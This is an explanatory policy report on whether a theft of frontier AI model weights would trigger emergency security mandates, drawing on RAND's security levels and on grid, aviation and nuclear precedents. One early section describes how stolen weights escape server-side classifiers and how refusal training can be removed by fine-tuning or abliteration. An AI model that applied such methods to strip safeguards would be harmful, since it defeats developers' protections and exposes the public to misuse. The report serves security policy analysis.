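# Whether a major model weight theft would trigger emergency security mandates on AI developers

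## Model weight theft, current protection, and what counts as an emergency mandate

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A modern model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and together they encode its knowledge and abilities. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep the weights of their best models private and let customers use those models over the internet. Weight theft means copying the weights without permission, whether through a network break-in, an insider, or access to the machines that store them.

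In the United States, binding security rules for an industry have often followed a crisis in that industry, as they did after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the 2003 blackout, and the 2021 Colonial Pipeline shutdown. AI developers have not yet had a comparable crisis involving their model weights. Whether the theft of a leading model would lead to emergency rules depends partly on what such a theft would involve and how well the companies guard against it now.

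### What a thief gets

The standard account comes from a 2024 study by RAND, a US research organisation, on how to secure the weights of frontier models. RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make AI development expensive. The study put the reported training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (its internal layout) and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

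A frontier model's size gives its developer some protection. Its weights take up terabytes, so copying them in bulk is easier to notice or block than copying a design document.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once a copy is out. Running the model requires no contact with the company that trained it, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original. RAND therefore described earlier leaks as irreversible, and added that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

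The safeguards do not survive the theft either, for reasons that differ between two kinds of safeguard. Some run on the developer's own servers: classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), logs of customer activity, and the power to close an account. None of these would apply to a stolen copy of the weights run elsewhere. In August 2026 Anthropic was offering the same weights under two names. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Mythos 5 was open by invitation only, while Fable 5 was for general release and had a broader set of blocking classifiers. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have the same model as Mythos 5, without Fable 5's classifiers.

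Developers train other safeguards into the weights by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can wear away these refusals with further training on a modest set of examples, or edit them out directly with a technique called abliteration. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that such changes can weaken a model's protections and leave its performance on tasks intact. The paper covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, but someone with a stolen copy could make the same changes. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once a user has the weights the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

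How much a theft matters also depends on what anyone can already download. RAND listed this as one consideration in deciding how tightly to guard a model. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some closed frontier models on certain tasks, though it concedes that K3 trails the best of them overall. The smaller that gap is, the less a thief gains by stealing a model that is already on sale.

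The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued that unreleased models are what a foreign government would most want to steal, since they include future products still in testing and specialised models that speed up AI research. Anthropic has at least one strong unreleased model. It told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains and does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

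### What does not count as weight theft

News coverage often conflates weight theft with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In a distillation attack, the imitator queries the target model as a customer would, usually through false accounts, and uses the answers to train its own model, which only approximates the target. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February 2026 complaint against three Chinese companies concerned 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. RAND included distillation in its list of attacks on weights because it was concerned with mimicry as well as copying. A narrower definition that excludes distillation suits a question about security rules, since securing the machines that store the weights does not stop a customer from collecting answers.

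Stealing source code or training methods is different from stealing weights. A model's architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know and an engineer can memorize. A rival who learns a method must still find the chips and data to use it. Two well-known breaches involved this kind of technical knowledge. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its systems were designed, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief fairly cites both as evidence of weak security at AI companies, but neither is reported to have involved the theft of a model's weights.

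Unauthorised use of a model also differs from theft of its weights, because a developer can shut off access to a model it hosts but not to a stolen copy. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then a restricted model, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* records that the contractors did not reach any weights.

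### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well a company protects its weights uses a scale from the RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier developers and national security officials, and listed 38 ways of gaining access to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method. Each security level on the scale is the protection a company needs against the matching class of attacker.

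| Security level | Attacker that a company at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes mark points on a continuum, so a strong criminal group may differ only slightly from a weak state operation. But eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes and open to at least one of the two stronger ones. A company can therefore defend itself very well against criminals and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service.

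The upper levels also rest on less agreement, since the experts gave similar estimates for weaker attackers but differed on stronger ones, especially on how readily states can draw on large stocks of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). They largely agreed that insiders were a serious danger. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

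### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of RAND's security benchmarks. Daily Sabah, which carried the Reuters account of the story, attributes this assessment to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. That evidence alone would be weak support for the claim. RAND also based the benchmarks on expert judgement, so two competent assessors could place the same company slightly differently.

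This claim has better support than the two unnamed sources. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* reports that Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since examined both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

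The strongest evidence is what Anthropic conceded four months earlier, in the weight security appendix of its August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July. Anthropic designed its current protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who string together new zero-days, and adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop them. (Anthropic uses its own scale, so its level 3 has no fixed relation to RAND's.) Excluding sophisticated insiders leaves part of RAND's level 3 in the table above uncovered, which fits Rosen's remark that the companies are not fully there.

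Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons. First, new computing capacity is coming online at many providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, AI models improve faster than defences do, so attackers gain more from them than defenders can absorb. Third, as Anthropic checks its customers more closely and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive compared with lawful and semi-lawful ways of extracting a model's abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls Model 2 the worst thing to lose and argues that leaving state attackers out of scope is not good enough.

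In the week of the Financial Times report, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some of the encryption that protects banking, communications and national security information. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, while a joint statement with other US officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. If that ability is in a model's weights, anyone who stole them would acquire it.

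### Known thefts

Public evidence of weight theft is scarce. In 2024 RAND counted one known case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked. It cited press reports on Meta's language model, which appeared online in early 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Reuters has also noted that few cases are known. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, raised weight theft in letters dated 30 September 2026. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder took a frontier model's weights.

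Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology and should put more resources into protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that "we are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the party decides to steal them, according to the committee's Democrats.

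None of this testimony describes a theft that has happened, but it suggests that a careful intelligence service could steal model weights without the theft becoming public. The most capable state operations are rare and secret, and a company that cannot stop one may well fail to detect it.

### What counts as an emergency mandate

Here, an emergency mandate means a legally binding security requirement that the government imposes within weeks or months of an incident, without the usual rulemaking. In the usual process, a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and answers them when it issues the final version, which often takes more than a year in total. A rule made this way counts as ordinary regulation, even if a crisis clearly prompted it. The clearest example of an emergency mandate is the security directive, a binding order that the Transportation Security Administration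 can issue without prior notice and comment.

Measures weaker than a mandate could follow a theft sooner, and press reports might well describe them as a crackdown. Guidance describes good practice, but companies are free to ignore it. The Cipher Brief article recommended guidance of this sort, regularly updated by the government's security agencies, along with a lead agency to coordinate help for the industry. Voluntary pledges include safety policies in which developers promise particular protections for particular levels of capability, but a developer can change its own policy. Procurement terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and a developer that dislikes the terms can give up the contract.

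The line between a mandate and a voluntary promise is less clear in practice. If the White House called three chief executives the day after a theft, it might get results faster than through any order, and the companies might feel they had no choice. Their promises would still fall outside the definition of a mandate, because the government could not enforce them in court and a later administration could let them lapse. The distinction matters most for Neuberger's demand, because she asked for a requirement, and the companies already receive advice and make promises.

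Whether a major weight theft would trigger emergency mandates depends partly on the incident. A foreign service that quietly copies an unreleased model causes no blackouts or queues at petrol stations, but a stolen model posted online for anyone to run, or used in an attack, might become what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the government's agenda. The response also depends on officials' powers. An agency that already has authority over the sector can act in days. Without one, officials must stretch a power written for something else or wait for Congress. An order drafted in haste also might not stop the attacker who prompted it. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which would slow development somewhat. Those changes require more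 than signing a compliance form.

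## The 2003 blackout, the Metcalf attack and the power grid's binding rules

In the summer of 2003, the companies running the American power grid followed reliability rules that nobody could enforce. The rules came from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary body that the industry set up after a 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. Member companies drafted NERC's standards, voted on them and funded it through dues. NERC could audit a company, but the company did not have to fix what the auditors found. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) mainly regulated the economics of wholesale power markets and interstate transmission. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position today, since each largely sets its own rules for protecting its model weights.

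Within five years the grid had federal cyber security rules with penalties behind them, and the event that led to them was an accident.

### How the blackout happened

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began in the northern Ohio territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The day was warm but not exceptional. At 13:31 a large generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, so FirstEnergy had to import more power over its transmission lines.

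At about 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed. It alerted operators, by sound and on screen, when important equipment went wrong. The server that ran it then failed, and by 14:54 the backup server had failed too. The company's computer support staff knew about the failures and were working on them, but for more than an hour nobody in the control room realised the alarms were not working.

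Meanwhile, starting at 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines, which carry power over long distances, shut down after touching trees the company had let grow too tall. Their load moved onto smaller lines, which also began to fail. Shortly before 16:06 an overloaded fourth line shut down, cutting the main path for power from eastern into northern Ohio. Lines and power plants across the region then shut down automatically to avoid damage, and the blackout spread as far as New York and Ontario within minutes.

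A regional coordinator called MISO should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but its analysis software was down for most of the afternoon. This was partly because an analyst had turned off the automatic trigger while fixing a fault and forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

The blackout affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The task force calculated that at 15:05, just before the first of the three lines failed, the system could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. It therefore blamed poor practice at FirstEnergy and at the organisations that oversaw the grid, rather than the weather or the demand for power. NERC identified seven violations of its standards, which it had no authority to enforce.

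The investigators also looked for an attacker, and they had reason to. A computer worm called Blaster had appeared three days before the blackout, and on 18 August a Middle Eastern news outlet published a statement, attributed to al-Qaeda, that claimed responsibility. The task force's security group, which included the Department of Homeland Security, the US Secret Service and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, found no evidence that an attacker or a worm had caused the blackout or contributed to it. A senior FBI official told Congress that the al-Qaeda claim was "no more than wishful thinking".

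Yet the search found weaknesses that an attacker could have used. Some companies controlled access to their systems loosely, installed software fixes haphazardly, or had linked their control networks to other networks. Although the blackout was an accident, 13 of the task force's 46 recommendations concerned cyber security (FERC, 2008), alongside others on tree-trimming and operator training.

### From the task force report to enforceable cyber rules

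The task force's first recommendation was that governments make reliability standards mandatory and penalize companies that broke them. It released its final report on 5 April 2004, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). Sixteen months later, on 8 August 2005, the Energy Policy Act became law. It added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the statute under which FERC regulates wholesale power.

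Under Section 215, FERC certifies a single private organisation to write reliability standards for the bulk power system, meaning the large power plants and high-voltage lines that serve whole regions. The organisation submits each standard to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC does not write standards itself, but it can order the organisation to submit one on a particular subject. Once FERC approves a standard, companies must comply with it, and either FERC or the organisation can penalise those that don't.

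FERC issued its procedures for choosing the organisation in February 2006 and certified NERC that July. NERC had campaigned for such a law. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 general reliability standards NERC had submitted. The cyber security standards took longer. NERC filed eight of them in August 2006, FERC's staff published a critical assessment that December, and the commission issued a proposed rule in July 2007. About 70 companies and organisations commented on it.

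FERC approved all eight standards in Order No. 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher, called them the first mandatory and enforceable cyber security standards for the American bulk power system, in remarks that Liquidmatrix's *FERC Order 706* (2008) reproduced from the trade press. FERC also approved NERC's timetable, which phased the requirements in over three years, so companies would not face audits against the full set until about 2010.

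| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2003 | Blackout | |
| 5 April 2004 | Task force releases its final report | Nearly 8 months |
| 8 August 2005 | Energy Policy Act becomes law | 16 months |
| 3 February 2006 | FERC issues procedures for certifying a standards body | 6 months |
| July 2006 | FERC certifies NERC | 5 months |
| 28 August 2006 | NERC submits eight cyber standards | 1 month |
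| 18 January 2008 | FERC issues Order No. 706 | Nearly 17 months |
| 7 April 2008 | The order takes effect | Under 3 months |
| About 2010 | First audits against the full set | About 2 years |

The cyber rules took effect more than four and a half years after the blackout, and full audits came about seven years after it. Congress passed an ordinary statute, and FERC followed the usual process of proposal, comment and final rule, so none of these steps was an emergency mandate. Before the rules took effect, the two longest waits in the table were for Congress to pass the law and for FERC to finish its rulemaking.

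### The text that already existed

Even this pace depended on work done before the blackout, because the law had been proposed years earlier. In the summer of 1996, two cascading blackouts hit the west coast, both after companies violated NERC's voluntary policies. The Secretary of Energy convened a task force, which recommended in September 1998 that Congress let FERC oversee a standards organisation with enforceable rules. FERC records that the Senate unanimously passed such a bill in 2000 and that President George W. Bush proposed the same thing in 2001. When the 2003 blackout task force reported in April 2004, two energy bills containing these provisions were already before Congress, and the task force urged Congress to enact them.

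The idea had therefore been stuck for about five years before the blackout and became law within two years after it. The bill might have passed without the blackout, since it was part of a large energy package with other supporters. But the timing and the task force's emphasis on the pending bills strongly suggest that the blackout played a part.

The cyber standards had a separate history. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NERC Acts on Electronic Security Concerns* reported that utility managers had known of serious flaws since at least 1997. That year, a federal advisory committee's assessment found that outsiders could reach some grid controls through utilities' office networks, that anyone with the right phone number could trip certain circuit breakers, and that some passwords had not been changed for years. According to the magazine, utilities did little until FERC threatened government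 action after the September 11 attacks.

NERC responded with an "urgent action" cyber standard, known as standard 1200. In *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard*, Noble (2003), who chaired the drafting team, asked NERC's voting members to approve it in a ballot from 12 to 21 May 2003 and warned that rejecting it might harm the grid's reliability. NERC's board approved the standard on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout (NERC, *Standard Authorization Request Form*, 2004).

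Standard 1200 was weak because companies certified their own compliance and faced no sanctions. It also left out the control systems that run power plants and other equipment, according to Control, a trade magazine for engineers. A year after the blackout, OODA Loop's *Protecting power grid seen as a slow process* (2004) summarised a report that work on the grid's computer defences was slow and that NERC had renewed the standard for another year.

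The request for a permanent replacement is dated 2 May 2003, also before the blackout. Drafting began in June 2004, the industry approved the text in March 2006, and NERC's board adopted it that May, according to a presentation by ERCOT (2008), which runs most of the Texas grid. These were the eight standards that FERC made binding in 2008.

The industry had already started writing cyber rules before the blackout, under pressure from a regulator. After the blackout, Congress created a power to make NERC's standards binding, and NERC had standards ready, or nearly ready, to submit. The industry's draft also limited what the government could get quickly, because FERC could not replace it with a tougher one of its own. FERC therefore approved the draft and ordered improvements to follow. After a theft of model weights, RAND's security levels would be an obvious starting point for rules, but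 RAND wrote them as a guide for companies, not as requirements that an inspector could check.

### The Metcalf attack

By 2013 FERC had the authority it had lacked ten years earlier. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 16 April that year, attackers began an assault on Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. A substation changes the voltage of electricity as it passes between parts of the grid, using large transformers that are slow to replace. In less than an hour, gunmen with rifles fired on 17 of Metcalf's transformers and did more than $15 million of damage. The company kept power flowing to all its customers.

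FERC did not order a physical security standard for almost ten months after the Metcalf attack. In February 2014, Jon Wellinghoff, who had been FERC's chairman at the time of the attack, described it in a series of press interviews. Senators Ron Wyden, Harry Reid, Dianne Feinstein and Al Franken then began to ask whether the grid had adequate protection against such attacks, according to Van Ness Feldman (2014), a law firm with energy clients.

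On 7 March 2014, about a month after the interviews, FERC used its section 215 power to order NERC to write a physical security standard (*Reliability Standards for Physical Security Measures*, 2014). NERC had 90 days, until 5 June, to submit it (National Law Review, 2014). The standard would require the grid's owners and operators to identify their most critical facilities, assess the threats to each one, and carry out a plan to protect it. FERC also wanted someone independent to check their work.

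According to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs NERC to Propose Mandatory Reliability Standards Regarding Physical Security Risks* (2014), FERC commissioner John Norris cautioned against overreacting to Metcalf and argued that cyber attacks, solar storms and natural disasters deserved equal attention and money. His worry was reasonable, since the grid had been open to physical attack for years and FERC ordered a standard against it only after senators had begun asking about Metcalf.

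NERC met the request, and FERC issued a proposed rule on the new standard and took comments. The proposal (FERC, 2014) would have required NERC to make two changes to the standard. FERC kept one of them when it approved the standard in November 2014. The final rule, *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (FERC, 2014), took effect on 26 January 2015.

A crisis can produce a rule only if it gets publicity and an agency has the power to act. The 2003 blackout was widely publicized, but no agency had that power, and binding cyber rules took more than four and a half years. In 2014 FERC already had the authority, so nobody had to wait for Congress, choose a standards body or settle who had to obey. The physical standard took effect less than a year after the press interviews about Metcalf.

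FERC had the same authority the morning after the attack as it had the following March, when it issued the order, and the damage had not changed. The main change was that a former chairman had described the attack in public interviews and senators had started asking about it. FERC presented the order as part of its ongoing oversight of the grid, and its staff may have been considering a standard for some time, but the order came so soon after the interviews that the publicity probably decided its timing.

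Like the Metcalf attack, a weight theft might not harm the public at first. Metcalf suggests that a quiet incident can still lead to binding rules if a credible insider describes it and an agency already has the power to require them. But a weight theft would be harder to describe, because Metcalf left 17 damaged transformers and security camera footage, while a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

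The physical security standard was also not an emergency mandate in the strict sense, but ordinary regulation done quickly. FERC's March order bound NERC but not the utilities, whose duties began only after NERC had drafted the standard and FERC had taken comments on it.

### Whether the rules made the grid safer

There is little direct evidence that the binding rules made the grid harder to attack. The best evidence is about what companies had to do. Control reported that the 2008 standards added penalties and brought control systems within the rules. The standards also required criminal checks on staff with access to critical systems, a defended boundary around those systems, and plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them.

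FERC found weaknesses in the standards it approved. The industry's draft let a company apply its "reasonable business judgment" to the requirements and, in places, accept a risk instead of meeting a requirement. FERC ordered NERC to remove both provisions. A more serious problem was that the first of the eight standards let each company use its own method to list its critical assets. Most of the other protections applied to the systems on that list, so a company could limit what it had to protect by listing fewer assets. FERC ordered outside review of the lists.

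In 2004, before NERC's standards were binding, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force complained that they were "frequently administrative and technical rather than results-oriented". The cyber standards that followed can also be criticized for rewarding paperwork. They contained 160 requirements, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)*, a presentation by a FERC official (Binder, 2008). Many require companies to identify, document, train or plan, all of which an auditor can confirm from records. A company could keep perfect records and still have a network that a skilled intruder could enter.

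But the task force also complained that some standards were too vague and had no measurable test of compliance, which let FirstEnergy interpret them to suit its existing practices. The two complaints are in tension, because a regulator can only penalise a company for breaking a rule that someone can check, and documents are the easiest thing to check. FERC described the same difficulty in 2008, saying that overly prescriptive standards become "one size fits all" and suit few of the grid's very different systems, while standards with too little detail let companies install flawed protection and are hard to enforce.

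The physical security standard dealt with this by letting each owner choose its protective measures and having an outsider review the choice. Alrich (2014), a consultant on grid security rules, compared this approach in *FERC Orders Physical Security Standards* to the federal rules for chemical plants, which have since lapsed. He argued that FERC wanted a standard quickly and that this was really the only way to get one. Detailed requirements like those for cyber security would have taken longer to write. The approach avoids some of the paperwork problem, but the result depends heavily on the owner's judgement and how hard the reviewer presses.

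The standard that FERC ordered after Metcalf is also narrow, covering only the most critical facilities on the bulk power system. On 3 December 2022, gunfire damaged two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. Up to 40,000 homes and businesses lost power, and one woman died as a result. The standard did not cover either substation because both were distribution substations, which supply local customers.

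## Security rules after September 11 for airports, reactors and chemical plants

On 11 September 2001, two years before the blackout, 19 al-Qaeda hijackers took over four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Officials soon worried that the next target might be a nuclear reactor, or one of the chemical plants that keep large stocks of toxic gas near cities. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry had very different security laws before the attacks, and those differences explain much of how quickly each one got new binding rules.

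| Sector | Federal power over security on 11 September 2001 | First new binding measures | Time after the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airports and airlines | A regulator with security rules and directives | Conditions for reopening airports, 12 September 2001 | 1 day |
| Nuclear reactors | A regulator that licensed every plant | Order to all plants, 25 February 2002 | 5½ months |
| Chemical plants | No agency with clear authority | Interim rule, April 2007 | 5 years 7 months |

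Aviation security rules would probably have changed fastest under any law, because the hijackers used airliners. Reactors and chemical plants make a fairer comparison, since the hijackers hit neither and officials thought both were likely targets. But the two industries also differed in ways unrelated to the law. The United States had 104 commercial reactors, whose owners were used to close supervision, and thousands of chemical sites of all sizes.

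### Airports and airlines

The day after the attacks, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta announced the conditions for reopening airports. Staff had to search every aircraft and airport before passengers could board, airlines had to stop checking in bags at the kerb, and only ticketed passengers could go past the screeners, according to a chronology by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), which regulated airline security at the time. The government did not need a new law to impose these conditions. The FAA was already issuing security directives to airlines, and a rule it had published that July covered how operators could comment on them.

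The FAA's ordinary rules took far longer. In July 2001 its advisory council told Congress that the FAA needed five years on average to finish a rule, and would need 15 years to finish those it was already working on. The FAA released final security rules on 17 July 2001, exactly five years after TWA Flight 800 crashed. The FAA (1997) had proposed them on 1 August 1997, in a text written before the crash. The rule for airlines did not take effect until 14 November 2001.

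President George W. Bush signed the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made passenger screening the job of federal employees instead of airline contractors.

The law also requires the head of the TSA to issue a regulation or security directive without notice, public comment or the Transportation Secretary's prior approval if he or she decides it must take effect immediately to protect transport. Executive orders that require a cost-benefit analysis do not apply. A seven-member board from the Defense and Justice departments, the CIA and other parts of government then has 30 days to ratify or reject the measure, which stays in force unless the board rejects it or the TSA withdraws it. Because Congress made the TSA responsible for security in every mode of transport,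 the agency could later use this emergency power on pipelines.

Congress thus responded to the attacks partly by giving the government a standing authority to use in future crises. It also set tight deadlines. The TSA had 30 days to set qualifications for federal screeners, 60 days to have a system in place for screening every checked bag, and a year to put federal screeners in the airports. For the general security rules, the FAA and TSA reused existing text. *Civil Aviation Security Rules* (2002), published three months after the signing, transferred the FAA's rules to the new agency and tightened them. The Code of Federal Regulations still lists that document as the main source of the security rules for airlines.

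Some of the new measures were closely tailored to the September 11 hijackings. Congress told the FAA to order stronger cockpit doors that stayed locked in flight, a sensible answer to the hijackers' method, and to put air marshals first on long nonstop flights "such as those targeted on September 11, 2001". The baggage deadline addressed a different threat, bombs in luggage. But airlines could meet it by matching bags to passengers, carrying a bag only if its owner had boarded. That would not stop a bomber who was prepared to die, as the hijackers had been.

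Poor compliance with the old rules was a separate problem. In autumn 2001, FAA audits found that the screening company Argenbright had broken background-check rules at 13 airports while already on probation over its hiring of screeners. Five days before Bush signed the law, the Transportation Department's inspector general told senators that airport security was noticeably tighter than before the attacks but alarming lapses remained (*Status of Airline Security After September 11, 2001*).

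The TSA kept using its directives long after the emergency. *International Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 46 directives in force for flights from foreign airports in March 2019. Twenty-eight dealt with threats such as explosives hidden in laptops, and 18 with weaknesses at particular airports, such as poor perimeter fencing. Under TSA policy, directives are temporary, and the agency should eventually cancel them or move their contents into airlines' regular security programmes. Yet 25 of the 46 were more than five years old, and several were more than ten.

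Airlines told the auditors that some revised directives were vague or hard to carry out, and that TSA officials had interpreted a requirement for searching aircraft cabins in different ways. They blamed the TSA for not involving them enough in the revisions. Skipping public comment can lead to such problems, since the companies that have to follow a rule are often the first to notice when it doesn't make sense. In 2020 the TSA set guidelines for ending directives within three to five years, with exceptions.

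The power has also proved broad. In April 2021 the oversight board ratified directives requiring masks at airports and on aircraft during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives and Emergency Amendment* (2021). Although the TSA can issue rules quickly, it may still be slow to fix its own weaknesses. At a 2019 hearing, House Oversight Committee chairman Elijah Cummings complained that auditors' warnings about vulnerabilities at the agency had gone unresolved for years.

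### Orders to nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also impose security rules after September 11 without a new law. Companies need an NRC licence to run a commercial reactor, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the commission change the terms of a licence by order.

After September 11, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first issued advisories, which recommended security steps without requiring them. On 25 February 2002, it issued its *Order Modifying Licenses* to every operating reactor, effective immediately. Operators had 20 days to submit a schedule and report any measure that was impossible, unnecessary or unsafe at their site, and until 31 August to finish. They could ask for a hearing, but the request would not suspend the order. They could also ask the commission to lift the order's immediate effect on the ground that it rested on "mere suspicion,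 unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC kept the required measures secret.

Unlike the grid rules, this was a full emergency mandate, though the NRC waited five and a half months to issue it. The commission explained that operators had responded adequately to the advisories, but the threat had lasted longer than expected, so the measures needed a firmer legal basis. When it announced the order, the NRC (2002) noted that some of the requirements formalised steps the plants had already taken. Operators may have been more willing to follow the advice because the NRC could make it mandatory whenever it chose.

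Another order in January 2003 tightened checks on people with access to plants, and a set of orders in April covered guards' training, fitness for duty and the size of attack a plant must withstand. Operators rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them on 29 October 2004, more than three years after the attacks.

NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) later turned much of the content of the orders into ordinary regulation and updated requirements that the commission had not significantly revised for nearly 30 years. The NRC had proposed the rule in October 2006, received 48 comment letters and held three public meetings. Existing plants had until 31 March 2010 to comply. Reactors were under binding orders throughout, so they had new protection despite the slow rulemaking.

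Cyber security rules for reactors were among the slower to develop. The February 2002 order had included some cyber requirements, but the 2009 rule was the first to give the subject its own section, which the NRC called a substantial improvement on the order. Each operator had to protect its digital systems against an attack of a defined strength and submit a cyber security plan within 180 days of the rule taking effect. The NRC had used the intervening years to learn from its inspections and mock attacks, and it added several requirements that the orders had not contained.

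### The design basis threat

The order on the size of attack revised the NRC's design basis threat, a description of an attacker whom a plant must be able to defeat. The design basis threat has been part of the NRC's rules since 1979. A regulator can use such a description instead of telling a company which locks and fences to buy.

The government first defines the attacker. NRC staff study intelligence and the tactics that terrorists have used, discussed or trained for, and other federal agencies review the result. The staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks to decide how many attackers to assume. The public rule gives only a general description. With the changes that NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) made permanent, it describes attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, know which equipment to hit, and may have help from insiders. They can come in one group or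 several, by land or water, and can combine an assault with a vehicle bomb. The description also includes a cyber attack. Secret documents specify details such as the weapons, and the NRC can update them without a new rulemaking if the changes stay within the public description.

The operator then writes a plan to defend its site against that attacker, covering guards, barriers, training and emergencies, and the NRC reviews it. The legal standard is "high assurance", so the plan does not have to guarantee success.

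Force-on-force exercises then test the plant's defences. A team playing the attackers studies them and chooses whether to concentrate in one place or split up and enter at several points. Since 2005 the law has required the NRC to evaluate security at each plant this way at least every three years. These exercises are a much better test than the audits of records used for the electric grid, but they are still simulations, and the mock attackers cannot be stronger than the official description allows.

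That description therefore determines how much protection the public gets. The NRC's test is whether a private security force "can reasonably be expected to defend" against the attack. Critics objected that this sounded like a limit based on cost, which the commission may not consider when it decides what level of protection is adequate. The NRC denied considering cost. It pointed to legal limits on the weapons private guards can carry, and said stricter criteria for the test would restrict its judgement.

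Congress's auditors gave the critics some support in 2006. They found that when the NRC revised the threat in 2003, its staff removed some weapons from the draft after industry objected, and that the process gave the appearance of being shaped by what companies considered reasonable to defend against. The auditors asked for clear criteria, which the commission declined to write into its 2007 rule. The public cannot judge who was right, because the number of attackers and their weapons are secret. Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The NRC replied that the government's own terrorism report had counted four separate hijackings, and that NRC staff had considered the different ways of counting.

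### Threats left to the government

The NRC does not require nuclear plants to stop a large aircraft deliberately flown into them, the method used on September 11. It argued that this would take military weapons such as ground-based missiles, and that decisions about those belong to the armed forces and other departments. It also relied on better airport security. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule supported "beamhenge", a ring of steel beams and cables around a plant to break up an approaching airliner, but the NRC rejected the idea.

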